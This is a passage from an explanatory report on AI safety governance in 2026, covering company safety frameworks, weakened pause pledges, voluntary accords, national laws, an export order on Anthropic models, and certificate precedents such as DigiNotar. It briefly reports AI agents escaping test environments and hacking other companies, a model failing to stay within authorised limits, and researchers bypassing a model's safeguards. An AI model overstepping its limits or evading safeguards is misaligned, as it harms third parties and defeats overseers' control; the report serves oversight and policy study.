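The latest independent grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones secret.

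| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both gradings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, though they used different methods and mostly different people. They differ slightly on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of the frameworks, and Meta's contained more specific commitments. They also scored an older version of Anthropic's policy than the one in force since February 2026.

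A company can ignore its own safety framework even if the framework scores well. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. An earlier draft of the framework set numerical limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking in July 2025, and the final version, which xAI published in August, no longer contained them.

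### Promises that companies changed

The strongest promise in any safety framework is to stop development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

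Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little to reduce the danger from its rivals' models. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop only when competition allows it gives outsiders much less to rely on. The new policy added regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but urges it to restore the old pledge.

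The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have since said they could support a pause, but none offered to pause first. Their support depended on the main companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

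Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, recounts that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Anthropic, by contrast, kept two of its limits and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

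### The pauses of 2026

Developers also paused work several times in 2026, though no law required it. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

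OpenAI went further in September. After new incidents, it said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

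Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so these decisions suggest that companies will sometimes put safety ahead of a release. They also suggest that a written pledge is a poor guide to what a company will do. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it still paused part of its training in the summer.

But the pauses followed incidents that had already happened, when carrying on might have harmed the companies more than stopping. The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence, which outsiders cannot measure. By 19 November, less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, *AI #195*. The new safeguards may have been excellent, but customers had to take OpenAI's word for it or wait for outside testers to report.

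### The June order and the September accord

Two voluntary schemes now apply to the most powerful models in the United States. The first is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

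Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday. The White House announced the resulting framework in August but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott and colleagues report. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to object.

The government sometimes asks for more than access. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks' *AISN #77* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July. In June, the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, days after its release. That order gives companies good reason to agree to later requests.

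The second scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for example for hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and access to systems the models shouldn't reach.
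2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certificate, and it doesn't specify what the auditors must test. Each company finds its own auditor, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

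CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet. None of these dates had passed when the White House announced them, so the first test of the accord is whether the six companies hire auditors by the December deadline.

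Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In November, Zvi described OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded", which suggests the company has kept at least part of its promise.

The accord avoids some faults of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. The accord sets precise deadlines and applies to companies that develop or deploy the most powerful models, but it still lacks public verification. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and neither Mondaq's account nor Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a duty to publish them.

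### What voluntary schemes have delivered

Signing a voluntary commitment quickly doesn't guarantee quick results. The companies that signed the White House commitments in September 2023 could document fewer than half of the indicators 15 months later. Supporters value voluntary schemes because they can move faster than legislation. Liu (2026) reports in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that a bill on AI and civil rights, first introduced in the US Senate in 2024, has still not received a vote. The accord's companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while California's registry of AI auditors doesn't have to open until December 2027.

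Another advantage of voluntary commitments is that they draw on companies' expertise. Rules written in advance can easily be wrong when even specialists don't understand the risks well, and Wildeford argues that companies should first show that a practice works. The gradings partly support this. Companies have between them developed enough good practices to reach 54% on SaferAI's criteria, which regulators might have struggled to do alone. But most companies haven't adopted their rivals' best ideas, and a voluntary scheme doesn't require them to.

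Voluntary schemes can also lead to law. Wildeford gives the example of airlines, which adopted safety practices that later became federal rules. One of the two more recent cases Liu compares is the voluntary cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014. Federal auditors began to organise their reviews around it in 2016, and a year later a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. Agencies that did badly risked losing part of their technology budgets. Several states, including Ohio, now give companies that follow such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

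The other case is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration announced in 2012 as a voluntary code that it hoped to turn into law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill too strict, and campaigners called it full of loopholes. No member of Congress sponsored it.

Liu attributes the difference to the government's bargaining power. The government could impose the cybersecurity framework on its own agencies and suppliers, but it had no similar power over companies such as Facebook. The framework is still voluntary for most private businesses. Two cases can't show how often voluntary rules become binding, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that AI rules might become binding first through government purchasing, since the government buys a lot of AI and could refuse to buy an agent without a safety certificate. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety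 Promises*, the White House was already considering whether to make the accord binding.

Promises can matter in court even if they never become law. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their agents against forged invoices, a developer that skipped the test is easier to sue. For the same reason, falling standards can help a careless company. Now that four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause, a fifth can argue that continuing was normal. A court may still decide that the whole industry was careless, but that is harder for the victim to prove. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found also makes it harder to prove that a company broke its promise, for example when it promised only to "consider" something.

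### Competition, self-grading and withdrawal

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that competition punishes whoever keeps a promise. Suppose two developers each have to choose between waiting for safety tests and releasing a model now. In this invented example, the first number is A's profit in billions and the second is B's:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

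Whatever B does, A earns one billion more by releasing now than by waiting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn two billion each, although they would have earned three billion each if both had waited. A penalty of more than one billion for releasing an untested model would make waiting the better choice for both.

Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy closely match this table, as do the conditions that developers attach to a joint pause. The table leaves out other losses, since a company whose agents break into other businesses may lose customers, staff and government goodwill. In the summer of 2026, those losses seem to have been large enough to make both OpenAI and Anthropic stop. They are much smaller before the danger becomes public, when a pause would do the most good.

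Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Publishing was a separate commitment, and Wang and colleagues refused to count it as information sharing. Salesforce took credit for paying people who find flaws in its software but didn't say that the offer covered its AI, and Wang and colleagues gave it no point for the claim. Such claims are a form of self-attestation, which American defence contractors also relied on for years to show that their cybersecurity was adequate. Anthropic's web page is more useful because it lists each of the company's promises beside the action taken, so outsiders can at least check the entries.

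One benefit of the freedom to withdraw is that a company can drop a promise that turns out to be useless or harmful. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification, and if a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is making a sensible correction or backing away from a promise. A public log of signed policies, like the log of certificates described earlier, would at least show every change and its date.

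A bank that deals with the wholesaler could face the same problem if it accepts the invoice agent partly because the model's developer has promised to retest the model every three months. The developer can drop that promise by editing a web page, and every hash in the agent's manifest will still match. The bank would be safer if the certificate expired unless the developer supplied new test results, or if the wholesaler's contract with the developer required the tests, so that the wholesaler could sue if the developer stopped testing.

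## What governments can require before an agent is released

A law, unlike a voluntary promise, still binds a developer that wants to withdraw. Most AI laws so far make developers publish safety plans, or let an authority act against a product already on sale. Few require approval before release. The table shows the main laws, orders and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who is covered | Approval before release? | Who can block | Penalty | Technical check? |
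|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, or in regulated products | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself | National authorities; notified bodies in some cases | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Model providers, with extra duties for the largest models | No | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
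| State laws: California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York; enacted in Illinois | Developers of the most powerful models | No, but Illinois requires outside audits | No state licensing body | Up to $1 million per violation in California | No |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | High-risk systems | Yes, from an outside body for listed systems | Certification bodies and regulators | Administrative or criminal | No |
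| China's filing rules | In force since 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Yes, in practice | Cyberspace Administration | Fines or suspension | No |
| US export order on Anthropic's models | Imposed 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence required after release | Commerce Department | Fines or prison under export law | No |
| US rule on remote computing | Issued November 2026 | Suppliers and data centres serving Chinese companies | Licence for computing, not for agents | Commerce Department | Fines or prison under export law | No, but customer checks |
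| American AI Security Act | Bill | Developers of covered models | Yes, within 30 to 60 days | National Security Agency (NSA), through its recommendations | Not reported | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Developers of the most powerful models | No | Commerce Secretary, for limited periods | Up to $10 million a day | No |
| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Developers of the most advanced models | Not settled | Federal government, subject to the courts | Not reported | Not settled |
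| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | The largest developers | No | A federal judge | Not reported | No |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not a bill | AI companies | Yes, for high-risk systems | Federal authorities | Perjury for false safety statements | Remote shutdown, but no certificate check |

Almost none of these measures cover the invoice agent. Paying suppliers isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, China's filing rules don't cover software that a company uses only internally, and the American laws and bills mostly apply to whoever trained the model. The wholesaler's bank would still have to set its own conditions.

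### Conformity assessment in the EU

Suppose the wholesaler also buys an agent that ranks job applicants. Hiring is one of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, so the agent's provider, the company that sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider does the following:

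1. It sets up a system for managing quality and writes technical documentation, which includes test results.
2. It checks both against the Act's requirements.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years.
4. It adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and toasters sold in Europe.
5. It registers the agent in an EU database.

For a hiring agent, the provider does all this itself, so the result is a self-attestation backed by the threat of a fine. A notified body, the kind of private certifier that missed the fraud at PIP, must take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, where older safety laws already require one. Its certificate can last up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the provider can renew it after a reassessment.

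The Act also allows changes that a hash check would reject. A provider needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", not after every small repair. Changes from learning after the sale don't count as one if the provider described in advance how the system would keep learning. But someone has to judge whether a change is substantial, and the provider does so first.

No provider has yet had to follow this procedure, so there is no record of how many unsafe systems the assessments stop. An amending law postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

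General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. A provider whose model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks and reduce the most serious risks. It doesn't need permission to release the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

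The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide sales, is large enough to influence when a large developer releases an agent. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a penalty of just over one billion made waiting for safety tests the better choice. The maximum fine reaches one billion for a company with worldwide sales of about 33 billion. If the company expected to escape detection half the time, the fine would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

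### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also tell the state about serious incidents and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish its reasons within 30 days, which voluntary schemes don't require. The law doesn't say how strict the framework has to be, so a developer can comply by following a lax one.

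New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now very similar. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have created a legal gate by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped the ban and left a law that relies on disclosure.

Among Illinois, California and Virginia, only Illinois requires third-party audits by law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. Virginia has only told officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

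### Approval in Vietnam and China

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts a high-risk system into use. The prime minister decides which of these systems need a certificate from an outside body, and providers of the others may do the assessment themselves. Systems that were already running have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. As in the EU, it is too early to judge the results.

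China has the longest experience with approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration to register a model before they launch it.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets pass marks for model tests. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the document, which later became a national standard. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of those it should answer.

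Certifiers elsewhere could usefully copy the Chinese test's limit on unnecessary refusals. An invoice agent that rejected every invoice would be useless, but it would pass a test that used only forged invoices. Other parts of the Chinese test are less worth copying. Many of the questions concern political speech, so the pass rate partly measures how well a model follows state censorship. The test also covers only what a model writes, not what an agent does with a bank connection.

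### The export licence for Fable 5

The United States has no law that requires approval for an AI model, but for 18 days in June 2026 it imposed a similar requirement through export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either version, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. An Associated Press report, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's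 most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. If each user had held a credential verifying their nationality, Anthropic could have blocked only the people the order covered, but it would have had to collect identity documents from millions of people beforehand.

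Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards. With their technique, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

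On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI was also limiting a new model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 30 June, the department lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company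 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The department based the order on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't clearly have that power already. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

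The episode also suggests that approval before release has limits. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a new technique within days of release. A gate that relied on the earlier tests would have let the model through, so whoever runs such a gate also needs a way to act after release. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

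### Bills in Congress

Several American proposals would create such a process. None has passed, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers while President Trump remains in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan interest in rules for the most powerful models but says it is uncertain what could become law.

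The American AI Security Act is the closest to a licence. MeriTalk reports that it would require developers to give the NSA, an intelligence agency, access to covered models before release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced the bill with a Republican colleague on 10 November. He argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

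Under the bill, the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. This stops an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also means that an overworked agency would let models through unexamined. Overwork is a real possibility, since OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 so quickly that, at the same pace, one developer's next model could arrive before a 60-day review of the previous one had finished. The bill would be safer if the government could reserve its most experienced testers for models whose early results look dangerous.

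The FRONTIER Act relies on outside verifiers and emergency powers, and lets developers release models without asking for permission. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the version that she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need a yearly audit to check that they follow their own safety framework. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verifier, again called an IVO. Every six months, the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

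A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill gives no method for weighing faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

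The developer would also choose its own IVO, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give IVOs a reason to be strict that those auditors lacked. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer failed to make.

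An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with new findings. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anyone who broke an order would risk a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

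No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This limit would make the June order harder to repeat, although the government could still cite a different reason, such as espionage. It would also leave the government without a remedy in less extreme cases. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the report found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which would fall far short of the bill's threshold.

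The July version would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. Lau and colleagues, summarising Politico's reporting, say Trahan has since been rewriting it. The new version would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could probably keep its audits. The rewrite would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

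Anthropic's draft bill sets a similar threshold but gives the decision to a court. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. A judge would be a check on an arbitrary order like the one Anthropic says it received. But few judges could assess a disputed test result without expert help, and a dangerous agent could do a lot of damage before the court ruled.

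In September, senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays this from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

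Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to go much further. Under her proposed National AI Charter Act, a company worth $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, prove in isolated government facilities that their high-risk systems were safe, and get federal approval before releasing those systems. Executives would sign safety statements every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a wholesaler that builds its own invoice agent would need a charter.

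### Duties on cloud providers

None of these instruments requires a computing platform to refuse an agent that lacks a safety certificate. A few laws come closer by giving a duty to someone other than the developer. When the EU's rules on high-risk systems start to apply, a company that resells such a system will first have to verify its CE mark and declaration. Public authorities won't be allowed to use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't. In 2023, China's industry ministry told app stores not to distribute apps that lack a government filing. People can do these checks by hand, but each is simple enough to automate.

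Cloud companies are an obvious place for such a duty because they run so many agents. An American rule from mid-November 2026 already makes data centres responsible for some of what they rent out. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send American AI chips to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of processing power. An NVIDIA H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of those chips. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and it applies to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such a customer.

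The Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't subject to export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Qazinform's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI chips*.

The rule requires a chip supplier to keep records of how the data centre finds out who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything, so the rule is fail-closed and people carry it out. A bipartisan House bill would similarly require American cloud companies to verify who their users are, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

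A similar law for agents could prohibit a cloud company from starting certain agents without a valid certificate. The company would install a verifier, such as the one in the Kubernetes example, along with the government's list of the keys of accepted certifiers. A fine for each uncertified agent it started would give the company a good reason to keep the verifier on. A manager at the wholesaler could no longer disable the check, because it would run on the cloud company's computers.

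A cloud company often rents out a bare machine and doesn't know what the customer runs on it. The chip rule avoids this problem because a company can count rented processing power and identify a customer without examining programs. To recognise an agent, the company would have to either inspect its customers' software, which many customers would refuse to allow, or ask for an attestation report from a TEE. A law could more easily start with services where the provider already supplies the model or the agent software. An operator could still move its agent to its own servers, and the invoice agent is small enough to move cheaply.

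The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that has lapsed, would have made it easier to connect these controls. It would have set up a federal office to review models and banned the release of risky ones, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, covers powerful models, AI chips and cloud computing in a single section on oversight.

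Newer bills concentrate on stopping agents that are already running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Jayapal's framework would let federal inspectors trigger the shutdown. Both would make companies build a control that the state could use, though an untested agent could still start running. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another of Gottheimer's bills, would set federal standards to help organisations find and stop unauthorised agents on their own networks, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). An organisation that knows which agents it runs can much more easily demand certificates for them.

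### Procurement and machine-readable certificates

A government can also require a gate through its contracts, without regulating anyone else. A health ministry could buy only agents that come with a signed certificate, and require its suppliers' platforms to block any other version from starting. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would similarly stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, and would bar those models from government devices. If suppliers had to provide a manifest with the hash of each model, the agency's computers could check those hashes against a list of banned models. A supplier could defeat that check by retraining a banned model slightly, so a list of approved models would be safer.

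Automatic checks also need certificates that a program can read, and EU law already provides some of the parts. The declaration of conformity must be machine-readable, and a system delivered digitally can carry a digital CE mark. The declaration must also contain the system's name and an "unambiguous reference" that identifies it. A hash of the manifest would serve this purpose well, but the Act doesn't require one, and a provider could comply with just a product name and version number. The Commission or the European standards bodies could recommend a common format that includes the hash. A verifier on the wholesaler's platform could then confirm that the hiring agent is the one in the declaration, although the provider would still be the one signing the declaration.

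## What happened when certificates became compulsory in other fields

No law yet requires computing platforms to block uncertified AI agents, so most of the evidence on compulsory certificates comes from fields that adopted them earlier.

| Field | What the certificate states | Who enforces it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | The holder controls this domain name | Browser makers | Nearly all page loads in Chrome use one |
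| Software | This publisher signed this file; for many Mac apps, also that Apple's automated scan found no malware | Microsoft and Apple | Strict for Windows drivers; users can usually override the check on ordinary programs |
| US defence contractors | The company meets up to 134 cybersecurity requirements | Defense Department contracting officers | Outside assessment suspended |

### How browsers spread HTTPS

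HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that carries web pages, encrypts the connection and requires the site to present a certificate linking its public key to its domain name. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Typically, the CA gives the applicant a random code and then looks for it at a set address on the site, which software can do in seconds.

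Browser makers did more than governments to make these certificates compulsory. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began giving away certificates in December 2015, and in July 2018 Chrome started labelling every site without HTTPS "Not secure". According to Google, the share of page loads in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. These figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much to the free certificates.

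Google increased the pressure only as compliance became cheap and common. In October 2025, it announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. If a browser had blocked such sites in 2015, more than half of all page loads would have failed, and many of its users would have switched to a competitor.

### The DigiNotar breach

A browser accepts certificates from dozens of certificate authorities (CAs), and most of them can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless CA can put every site at risk. In June 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. According to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, a routine check on 19 July found 128 certificates that DigiNotar had not meant to issue. Staff revoked them, and over the next eight days found and revoked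 another 204. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate that the attackers created for Google's domain on 10 July. Its use rose sharply on 4 August as somebody impersonated Google to people in Iran, probably to read their e-mail. About 300,000 internet addresses encountered the certificate, over 99% of them in Iran. The attack became public only after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the attackers created it.

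Fox-IT counted 531 fraudulent certificates but couldn't be sure it had found them all, because the Google certificate didn't appear in DigiNotar's own records. DigiNotar's revocation service made this gap worse by normally returning "good" for certificates that DigiNotar had no record of, as the technical standard allowed. DigiNotar changed that response to "revoked" on 1 September. The revocation service for an agent's safety certificate should also reject any certificate that isn't in its records.

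DigiNotar kept its servers in a physically secure room, but one weak password gave access to all of them over the network. This weakness persisted despite an outside firm regularly auditing the company and testing its defences, so audits of a certifier can fail too.

Since nobody could list all the forged certificates, browser makers stopped accepting any certificates from DigiNotar, as De Tomas Colatin explains in *DigiNotar (2011)*. They removed its root keys from their lists of trusted keys, which also cut off its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request, so that officials could replace their certificates. DigiNotar's parent company had said that the breach would have little material impact on the business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes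 e-Government in the Netherlands*, but DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

### Certificate Transparency

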